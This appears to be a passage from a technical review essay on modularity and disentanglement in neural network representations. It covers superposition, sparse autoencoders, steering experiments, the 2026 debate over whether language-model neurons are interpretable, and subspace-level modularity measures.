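The mixing was also fairly easy to repair. A linear regression from the two mixed dimensions to the two factors lowered the mixing score from 0.38 to 0.17 with 100 labelled images, and to 0.15 with 10,000. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor often gave a perfect DCI-D, even with strongly correlated data.

Separating correlated factors can improve performance if the constraint isn't too strict. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that forcing the parts of a code to be completely independent makes predictions worse when the factors are correlated, even if the training data include full labels. Requiring only conditional independence produced codes that still worked when the correlation changed. Almudévar and colleagues later made the same correction to the definition of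 modularity.

### Why a decoder fails with a perfect code

*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) cites two studies in which the disentanglement of VAEs was unrelated, or even inversely related, to their performance on new combinations of factors. More recent work has tried to find out what else a network needs to perform well on such combinations.

*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reduces the problem to drawing one blurred dot. The decoder receives the dot's horizontal and vertical coordinates through separate neurons, so its input is modular by construction. The training images include every horizontal and every vertical coordinate, but none has the dot in a central square.

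When Liang and colleagues asked for a dot well inside that region, the decoder drew several dots. The output was roughly the sum of two familiar pictures, one with dots at the requested horizontal coordinate and one with dots at the requested vertical coordinate. The decoder had memorised the training images and was overlaying them instead of combining the two coordinates into one location.

They then followed the coordinates through the decoder's layers and found that the layers gradually mixed them again. Their measure of separation at each layer is

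1 − |g_xy| / (|g_xx| + |g_yy|),

where g_xx and g_yy measure how strongly the layer's activity responds to each coordinate, and g_xy measures how far the two responses overlap. If the responses are perpendicular, the overlap is zero and the result is 1. A code that stores the sum and difference of the coordinates would also get 1, so this is a measure of perpendicular directions and not of modularity.

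The decoders did succeed when Liang and colleagues forced them to turn each coordinate into a full-sized picture before combining the pictures, either by changing the network or by carefully choosing the training images. For example, the horizontal coordinate could become a vertical stripe and the vertical coordinate a horizontal stripe, with the dot where they cross. This is a toy problem, but it is convincing evidence that a modular code is not sufficient. How the later layers use the code matters at least as much.

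The type of factor also matters. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested models that represent each object in a scene separately. The models handled new rotations of a shape when the rotation changed the arrangement of its parts but not the local details.

Larger models provide some more favourable evidence. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) cites a 2024 study of CLIP models, which place images and captions in a shared space. The models with higher DCI scores were more accurate on unusual pairings of objects and attributes. This is a correlation across trained models, which may differ in many other ways.

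The 2026 paper argues that a model that handles every combination perfectly must represent an input as a sum of separate parts, one for each concept. Its title indicates that those parts should also be perpendicular. But perpendicular directions don't have to lie along single code dimensions, so the argument doesn't require modularity even if it is right. As recently as August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) described the relationship between disentanglement and this kind of generalisation as unclear.

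### Do networks need selective neurons?

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the neurons in image classifiers that responded to a concept people had labelled, such as a lamp or a dog. They then rotated the activity of a whole layer. A later layer can undo the rotation, so the network's ability to classify images doesn't depend on the original axes. But far fewer of the rotated dimensions matched a concept, so the original axes did make the network easier for people to interpret.

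Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, went further and changed how selective the neurons became during training. For each neuron, they compared its average activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Selectivity is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. The average selectivity was added to the training objective so that it could be rewarded or penalised.

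Class selectivity is related to modularity but differs from it. The classes are different values of one factor, so a neuron whose activity is 1 for the first of ten classes, 2 for the second, and so on could be perfectly modular, even though its selectivity is only 0.33. A neuron that fires only for dogs, but more strongly when the dog is on the left, has a selectivity of 1 but mixes two factors, class and position.

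In ResNet18, trained on a data set of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. A stronger penalty lowered selectivity to 0.12, with accuracy about the same as without a penalty. In a second network, the penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of 20 while lowering accuracy by only about 2 percentage points.

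The penalty could have rotated a network's selective directions away from single neurons without removing them. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the weighted sum of neurons with the highest selectivity. That maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity rather than just moving it to other directions. This makes the experiment stronger evidence than the rotation test, which only showed that selective axes were unnecessary.

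Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy significantly even at the weakest setting, and at the strongest, accuracy was only about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the simple explanation that most neurons had become inactive. Their networks only classified images, so the effect may be different for other tasks or for language models. Still, the result is a reason to measure accuracy when training networks towards one meaning per neuron.

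## Are the neurons and features of large networks modular?

Every score described so far compares a code with a predefined list of factors. Nobody can write that list for a large language model, because text varies in language, topic, tense, tone and many other ways, and there is no record of the choices that produced a particular sentence. Without an agreed list, we can't make a table of the mutual information between each neuron and each factor.

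There might also be more factors than code dimensions. If each of a layer's 10,000 neurons depends on at most one factor, the layer can represent at most 10,000 factors, so any layer of that size that represents more must have some neurons that mix them. Zhou and Klindt's theorem about when single-factor neurons are optimal assumes as many neurons as factors, so this problem doesn't arise.

Researchers who study the internals of large networks therefore tend to ask whether each neuron has a single meaning. They usually look at the inputs that activate it most and judge whether those inputs have something in common. They also talk about "features" instead of factors. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, and it may not match anything a person would have listed as a factor.

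### Polysemantic neurons

A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is monosemantic. A well-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If "contains a cat" and "contains a car" are separate factors, this neuron informs about both, so it isn't modular.

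A monosemantic neuron can also fail to be modular. Suppose half of all objects are red and, independently, half are cars, and a neuron is 1 for red cars and 0 for everything else. It has about 0.31 bits of mutual information with colour and the same with type of object, so if those are the only two factors, its Modularity Score is 0. Most people would still call the neuron monosemantic, since "red car" describes it fully. They can decide that "red car" is a single concept after seeing which inputs activate the neuron, whereas modularity depends on factors chosen in advance.

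### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues against treating the two terms as synonyms. Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity that researchers observe. According to this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, with the directions nearly perpendicular to each other.

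Here is a small example with three features and two neurons. The directions can't all be perpendicular in two dimensions, so they are 120° apart:

| Active feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither is modular. A later layer can still identify the active feature by measuring how far the activity points in each feature's direction. If only A is active, the results are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and setting negative values to zero leaves only A. If A and B are both active, their results are each 0.5 instead of 1, so the later layer underestimates both.

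Large layers have much more room for features because random directions overlap less in higher dimensions. Two random directions in a space of n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. If 40 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps with a given direction add up to roughly √(40/4,096), or 0.1. The scheme therefore works well as long as few features are active at once.

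Neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. The features might be perpendicular but not lined up with the neurons, as in the rotated codes discussed earlier, or the network might represent them non-linearly. In the first case, there are at most as many features as neurons, and a rotation is enough to separate the features. Separating features in superposition requires a code with more dimensions than there are neurons.

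### How sparse autoencoders look for single meanings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to provide this larger code. It takes the activity of one layer, a vector h, and turns it into a longer list of features f, from which it has to rebuild h:

f = ReLU(Wh + b) and ĥ = Df + c,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W, D, b and c are learned. A common version minimises

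‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises the total activity of the features, so that only a few are active for any one input. Other versions limit the number of active features directly. Top-K SAEs, for example, keep only the K most active features.

In the example with three features, suppose B is active, so h is (−0.5, 0.87). An SAE that has learned a feature in that direction can rebuild h with one feature at an activity of 1. An SAE whose features point along the neurons' axes needs two features, with a total activity of 1.37. The penalty therefore favours the directions the network uses, as long as few of them are active at a time.

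The penalty can also merge factors. Suppose "red" and "car" have perpendicular directions but nearly always occur together. If all feature directions have length 1, two separate features would have a total activity of 2 for each red car, while a single "red car" feature pointing halfway between them would have an activity of only √2, or about 1.41. Sparsity favors having few active features, which can conflict with having one factor per feature.

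### A test with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated text with a known list of factors. They used a random grammar to produce 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also make two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occur together more often. They ran the sentences through two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE on the models' internal activations.

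All the SAEs scored high on DCI-D and on both measures of how easily the concepts could be recovered, but low on completeness. Their codes therefore look modular but not compact, since most features were sensitive to only one of the four concepts, while each concept was spread over many features. A classifier generally needed about ten features before its accuracy on a concept stopped improving.

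There is some reason to doubt the high DCI-D, because an SAE has far more features than the four concepts here, and Joshi and colleagues found that spare dimensions can raise DCI-D even for a thoroughly mixed code. But the models' original activity also has many more than four dimensions, and it didn't score high. Extra dimensions can't easily explain that difference, so the SAE features probably are more modular than the original dimensions, at least for these concepts. A feature that combined tense with something outside the list would still score as perfectly modular.

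Concepts were harder to recover when they were correlated, though not for every method. Mueller and colleagues measured recovery by the highest correlation between each concept value and any single feature. Probes, which are classifiers trained on the labels, did better than the SAEs until the correlation between the concepts in the training sentences passed 0.9. Probes and one type of SAE got worse once that correlation rose above 0.5. An SAE trained on the differences between pairs of inputs stayed steady even when the two values always occurred together. This fits the earlier results on image encoders, where training on pairs supplied information that single images could not.

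#### Steering a feature

Mueller and colleagues then changed features while the models were running, which researchers call steering. For each concept value, they took the feature that correlated with it most and set it to five times the highest value it had reached in the training data. They converted the altered features back into ordinary activity, let the model finish, and used a classifier on the last layer to see how the log-odds of every concept value had changed. A feature's selectivity is

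selectivity = |effect on its own concept value| / Σ |effects on the values of other concepts|.

Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the type of SAE and the correlation between concepts. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is roughly half as large as the intended one. At 0.84, a typical side effect is about 15% as large as the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, and the highest score was 1.29.

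When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. So the side effects came from the individual features rather than from interactions between them.

This is strong evidence that a high DCI-D doesn't guarantee selective control, but it is less clearly evidence against modularity. Under the interventional reading, the test is whether changing the tense of a sentence moves a feature that is supposed to represent something else. Steering tests the reverse, whether moving that feature changes how the model handles tense. If a model has learned that scientific writing often uses the passive, then turning up a perfectly modular "science" feature should make the passive more likely. Mueller and colleagues also cite a finding that the features that detect a concept in the input are almost entirely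 different from those that control it in the output. And a feature at five times its usual maximum may affect the model in ways it never does in normal use.

### Five criteria for a single meaning

Researchers who have no list of concepts need some other standard. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from 2026, finds that they use five, and that a neuron or feature can pass one and fail another. None of the five is the same as modularity, as these examples show:

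| Criterion in use | A unit that could meet it without being modular |
|---|---|
| It fires on a coherent set of inputs | fires only for red cars, so it depends on colour and type |
| It reliably detects a particular concept | detects every dog, but fires more strongly when the dog is on the left |
| It has a short description in ordinary language | fires for "Paris or porridge" |
| It plays a single causal role in the model | makes the same next word likelier in texts on unrelated topics |
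| It can't be split into smaller components | computes whether two properties match, where only the match matters later |

The paper argues that only two conditions make a unit monosemantic. The unit must correspond to a single variable that matters causally in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail. The other criteria give inconclusive evidence or describe what makes a unit easier for people to understand.

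Both conditions refer to the variables the model uses, while modularity refers to the factors behind the data. They therefore don't require a list of those factors, but someone still has to decide which variables the model uses and how finely to divide them. A neuron that responds to cars in general might count as monosemantic if "car" is a single variable, but not if sports cars and taxis are separate variables.

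The scores in recent work test different criteria. DCI-D and correlation with a labelled concept measure how well a unit detects something on a list, but they can't reveal a second meaning that isn't on the list. If a judge can predict from a description when a neuron will fire, the description is useful, but it may name several unrelated things. Steering measures causal effects, which can be broad even if the unit responds to only one thing. These differences matter in the dispute that began in October 2026, because the two sides often cite different kinds of evidence.

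### "Already clean"

Before the dispute, some evidence already suggested that neurons had been dismissed too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons of language models are as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used this to trace which neurons cause a particular behaviour. "Neuron" has a narrower sense here than in the test with four concepts, meaning a hidden unit in a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes each token, or piece of a word, separately.

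*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood without a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence, including the 2019 discovery of a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons.

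*MIT Technology Review* reported that Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both. This would make the neuron monosemantic. Whether it would also be modular depends on whether "contains a V shape" was on the list of factors before anyone looked at the neuron. The V-shape account could be tested, since it predicts that a V without a cat or a car should activate the neuron and that a cat's face with the V removed should not.

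Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the network size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Across a 300-fold range of sizes, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things, so one car neuron in a small network corresponded to several neurons for specific cars in a large one.

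If that is right, some earlier evidence may apply only to old architectures. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explained the image classifier AlexNet less faithfully and less understandably than principal components. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this result is weak evidence about the improved network.

#### The 90% estimate

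For language models, Cammarata's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. A neuron in this model can have positive or negative activity, and the audits treated each sign as a separate "pole". About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters.

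These figures differ greatly from earlier ones. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the networks.

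The estimate also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it has more jobs if the weak responses count. Some of its apparently unrelated responses turned out to occur just before the word "boat". The tool had missed this pattern because it analyzed only the preceding text.

Cammarata explains much of the remaining polysemanticity as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding to additional, related things as training continues. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Even with this explanation, the neuron isn't modular, because its activity informs about both a spelling and a phrase. Someone who knew only about the spelling would misread the neuron when it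 responded to the phrase.

#### Early criticism

*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises reactions to the essay that *MIT Technology Review* collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave outsiders an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

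Potts's objection was fair in October, when the evidence was mostly examples and rough estimates. The essay calls itself a working hypothesis. Goodfire published more systematic measurements three weeks later.

Hilton's objection is harder to address with better labels for neurons, because someone could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata agreed that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, and said some people had taken the claims too far.

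### Goodfire's measurements

In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Each layer of such a model has many separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

They first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activity above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

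They then traced, for cases where each neuron mattered, which earlier parts of the network drove it and which later parts used its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the rest. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

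- A judge model used them to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activity, and recovered 73% of the damage that removing the neuron had caused, as a share of what could be recovered.
- Text written from the description could activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

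The second test is the most demanding, because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, not just whether it fires. A vague description may be enough to pass the first test, because random text is usually about something else. None of the three tests requires a neuron to have a single meaning, since a description such as "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" could do well on all of them. Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that their results don't show that every neuron means one thing.

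#### Does the sparsity hold in other models?

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold over the same range, so the number needed on each token rose about 20-fold. The other families of dense models, which have no experts, showed the same pattern:

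| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when the count includes its shared expert, a block that processes every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Their rule then keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%.

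The router may also account for some of the apparent selectivity. Neurons in experts seem unusually selective when researchers test them only on the tokens the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when researchers sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, so much of the selectivity there came from the sorting. The study didn't include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

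The replication is a good reason not to describe large models as simple. It is weak evidence about modularity, because 286,000 neurons could be active on one token with each informing about a different factor. It is closer to evidence about how much a person would have to read to follow a single prediction. It did not test the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test in a separate labelling study.

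### What a neuron adds to the output

Later in November, Anthropic published a different kind of evidence in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. An MLP neuron multiplies its activity by a fixed vector and adds the result to the running total that passes from layer to layer. The vector fixes the contribution's direction, and the activity sets its size and sign.

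For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely. It fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by those inputs, but its output shows one simple function, which was missing from an automatic description of its inputs.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. We would expect this from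 a code that isn't compact but may still be fairly modular.

The result depends partly on the lens, which uses the average effect that small changes inside the model have on later parts, taken over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt this average, and they propose a version that mostly discards them. Noise could hide a second concept or create a false one, so it isn't obvious whether it would raise or lower the 1% figure.

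In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons are useful. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results support using neurons as practical tools, but don't show whether they are modular. A neuron might be a mediocre detector because it has a second meaning, or because it covers only part of the concept and other neurons cover the rest.

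### Do these findings amount to modularity?

Cammarata's estimate counts poles, whereas modularity is a property of the whole neuron. Suppose a neuron's activity is 1 for passages about ships, −1 for passages about cooking, and 0 for passages about neither or both. Each pole corresponds to one topic. But if each topic occurs independently in 1% of passages, knowing the neuron's activity removes about 98% of the uncertainty about whether a passage is about ships, and the same share for cooking. The neuron's MIG-sup is therefore 0, and so is its Modularity Score if those are the only two factors.

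This kind of mixing causes little trouble for a reader, who can tell the topics apart by the sign of the neuron's activation. Splitting the neuron into two non-negative dimensions, one for each pole, would also make each dimension almost perfectly modular. Counting poles amounts to scoring that larger code, which has twice as many dimensions. This is reasonable, but if 90% of poles inform about one factor, it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons do.

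The real share could be higher or lower than it seems. If 90% of poles are clean, and whether one pole of a neuron is clean doesn't depend on the other, about 81% of neurons have one main job on each side. Some of these would be modular because both jobs belong to the same factor, such as the past tense on one side and the present on the other. Others may use only one pole, as the "John" neuron seems to do, since it contributes only through negative activity. The rest of the 81% would inform about two factors.

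The Anthropic result has a similar gap, because it counts only cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron that contributes one concept in half of its texts and an unrelated one in the other half would never add to the 1%, yet someone who saw only its activity couldn't tell which concept was involved. Modularity requires the neuron to inform about the same single factor in every text. The 1% is also a share of sampled cases, not of neurons.

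Looking at outputs also changes which factors are considered. The "John" neuron informs about a single property of the next word, but it also informs about the topic of the text, since both password cracking and the Gospels are more likely topics when it fires. It is modular if the list of factors contains only possible next words, but not if the list includes topics. Someone who wants to know what the model is about to write needs the list of next words, while someone who wants to detect discussions of password cracking needs the one with topics.

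Weak activity causes another difference. Goodfire's experiment showed that the model barely uses most of it, so someone explaining the model has good reason to ignore it, but mutual information still includes it. If a neuron's weak activity reliably distinguishes steam engines from other topics, the neuron informs about steam engines even if no later neuron uses that activity. A score could reasonably exclude this information, but it would then measure what the network uses rather than what the neuron carries.

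The choice of text matters as well, because a neuron that has one meaning in ordinary text may have another in text that the researchers never tried. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, starts from the premise that people wanted interpretability largely to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

A more direct test would be to choose a list of properties in advance, change one at a time in otherwise identical texts, and record which neurons respond. Mueller and colleagues' generated sentences would make this possible for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Covering Cammarata's claim would require measuring each neuron's positive and negative activity and reporting results for whole neurons as well as for poles.

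## Should single dimensions or whole subspaces be modular?

A network could represent factors separately even if none of its neurons had a single meaning, because the directions it uses need not line up with its neurons. An alternative to modular dimensions is therefore to require a separate subspace for each factor, where a subspace is a group of directions in the code that may or may not coincide with coordinates. The rotated code that mixes two factors in every dimension would meet this requirement, since each factor still has its own direction.

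Carbonneau and colleagues already define modularity partly this way: a factor should affect only one part of the code, and no other factor should affect that part. They doubt that one dimension could describe a facial expression or the sounds of speech. But their parts are still sets of coordinates, so rotating the code would mix them.

### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, separate three levels of modularity. They multiply a network's activity h by a square matrix Q and cut the result into blocks:

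Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

One block is for function A, one is for function B, and the residual block keeps everything else. The levels differ in which matrices they allow:

- **Unit:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- **Orthogonal:** Q may rotate the activity, which preserves all lengths and angles.
- **Linear:** Q may be any invertible matrix whose condition number stays below a limit, so the directions it separates need not be perpendicular.

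Each level includes the ones before it. Suppose neuron 1 holds a + b and neuron 2 holds b, where a and b are two factors. This code passes only at the linear level. Subtracting neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives a, and neuron 2 alone gives b. The directions of these two readings aren't perpendicular, so no rotation can turn both into coordinates. A linear map can, and its condition number is only about 2.6.

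The linear level is easy to satisfy if we consider only information. Whenever one weighted sum of the neurons recovers a and a different one recovers b, those two sums can serve as rows of Q. Almost any code with linearly readable factors would pass, so this level is hard to distinguish from explicitness. Saha and colleagues therefore add a causal test.

### Removing one subspace at a time

They took their main test from a 2019 study by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks, which carry activity from one time step to the next, on many cognitive tasks. Yang's team found groups of specialised neurons in some networks, but not in those that used the tanh function, which keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1.

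Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 such tasks at once. Their main comparison is between two tasks that share no computation. In "Anti" the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. The procedure was:

1. Train a network until it is more than 95% accurate on every task.
2. Record its activity during Anti and DM1. Train Q, together with a simple linear readout for each block, so that z_A is enough to perform Anti and z_B is enough to perform DM1.
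3. Run the network on 500 new trials of each task. At every time step, apply Q, set z_A to zero, undo Q and let the network continue.
4. Do the same with z_B, and measure how much accuracy falls on each task.

If removing each block harms its own task and spares the other, neuroscientists call the result a double dissociation. The double-dissociation index (DDI) is

DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop),

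where a drop is a loss of accuracy as a proportion of trials. If removing z_A cost 60 percentage points on Anti and 10 on DM1, and removing z_B cost 50 on DM1 and 5 on Anti, the index would be 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A network that guessed directions at random would still be right about a fifth of the time, so the practical maximum is around 0.8.

| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
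| Unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

At the level of single neurons, Saha and colleagues assigned each neuron to a task by comparing how much its activity varied during the two tasks. Searching for a better assignment raised the result for the tanh networks only to 0.08. So these networks kept the two tasks partly separate, but along directions that don't align with individual neurons.

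The networks that used the softplus function, which gives only positive outputs, had specialised neurons. This fits the theory of Whittington and colleagues that non-negative activity favours one factor per neuron. In the softplus column, the best linear result is lower than the best rotation result. Every rotation is a linear map, so this can only happen because the search for Q is imperfect.

The main figures come from one pair of tasks, chosen because they have nothing in common. Saha and colleagues tried two other pairs out of a possible 55. In both, one task reuses the other's computation, and even the best linear map gave an index of at most about 0.05. This gives some support to the method, because a search that could separate any pair of tasks would have separated these too. But the results don't show how often the tasks in a network are separable.

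The index also differs from modularity as this literature defines it, because it shows which subspace the network needs for a task, not which factors a dimension informs about. A second experiment shows how much the two can differ. Networks saw moving coloured stimuli and had to report either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Saha and colleagues found one direction that predicted motion strength well (R² = 0.77) and another that predicted colour strength about as well (0.76). The two directions were almost perpendicular, so they look like a modular pair, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

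Only larger subspaces, found with a linear map, made a difference in these networks. No tested rotation gave an index much above zero. Removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, close to chance, and left colour at 84%. Removing the colour subspace had the reverse effect. Removing the residual block lowered both accuracies to about 72%, so some of the information the network uses lies in neither subspace.

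### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues also looked for subspaces in pretrained vision and language models. They had no task to train a readout on, so they trained Q with contrastive learning, which places matching inputs close together. For images, they redrew 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles and trained Q so that one block grouped images by content and another grouped them by style.

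They scored the result by retrieval. For each of 10,000 new images, they found the 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace and counted how many shared its style or its content. The style ratio below is the number of style matches in the style subspace divided by the number in the content subspace. The content ratio is the equivalent for content. A ratio of 1 means no separation. These are the results for Swin-Base, an image classifier:

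| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 |

Most other vision models showed the same pattern. The exception was the ResNet family, where both ratios stayed below 1.3 even with a linear map.

For language, the two functions were syntax and meaning. A language model wrote sentences with the same grammatical form but different words, to supplement existing paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, grouping neurons did not separate syntax from meaning at all, while rotations and linear maps separated them substantially. In Pythia-410M, a smaller model, even grouping neurons gave some separation. The result for meaning is less secure than the one for syntax because paraphrases often share words, as Saha and colleagues point out. A subspace that recorded only vocabulary could score well.

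All of these results come from retrieval, with no ablations. They show that information about style and content can be extracted separately, but not that the models use it separately. The motion experiment makes that gap hard to ignore. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether a model can still judge texture but no longer recognise objects.

### A circle of weekdays

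Some features seem to need more than one dimension however the axes are rotated. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible, because each could vary without the other. A circle is irreducible because, whichever way the axes are turned, one coordinate must be zero when the other is at its maximum.

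They found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse autoencoder features that point in similar directions. One group held the days of the week, in order around a circle, and another held the months. To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activity for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of that layer's activity with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole layer's activity from a question about the other day.

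Like the sine and cosine argument, this is a good reason not to require one dimension per factor. We can still require each dimension to be modular, since both of the circle's coordinates can be modular.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) provide better evidence for separate subspaces in *Spokes, not a Ring*, although they set out to test something else. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that combined a weekday with a time of day. The weekdays lay on a circle in one plane, and 99.8% of the variation due to clock time lay outside that plane. Pushing the activity halfway towards the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction associated with early or late times changed it by one to two hours. This is half of a double dissociation, since they don't report whether the push along the time direction left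 the weekday unchanged.

The same study weakens another interpretation of the circle. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the arcs between days might represent the time of day, because phrases such as "very late on Monday" moved the activity slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues found that phrases about the weather moved the activity about as far. In the model, the circle consisted of seven separate states, and the positions between them meant little.

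Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses a circle to store the month named in a question, but doesn't find the answer by moving around it. Asked for the month six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied activity from an ordinary sum such as 6 + 8 into other questions about months, the model answered "February" to those too.

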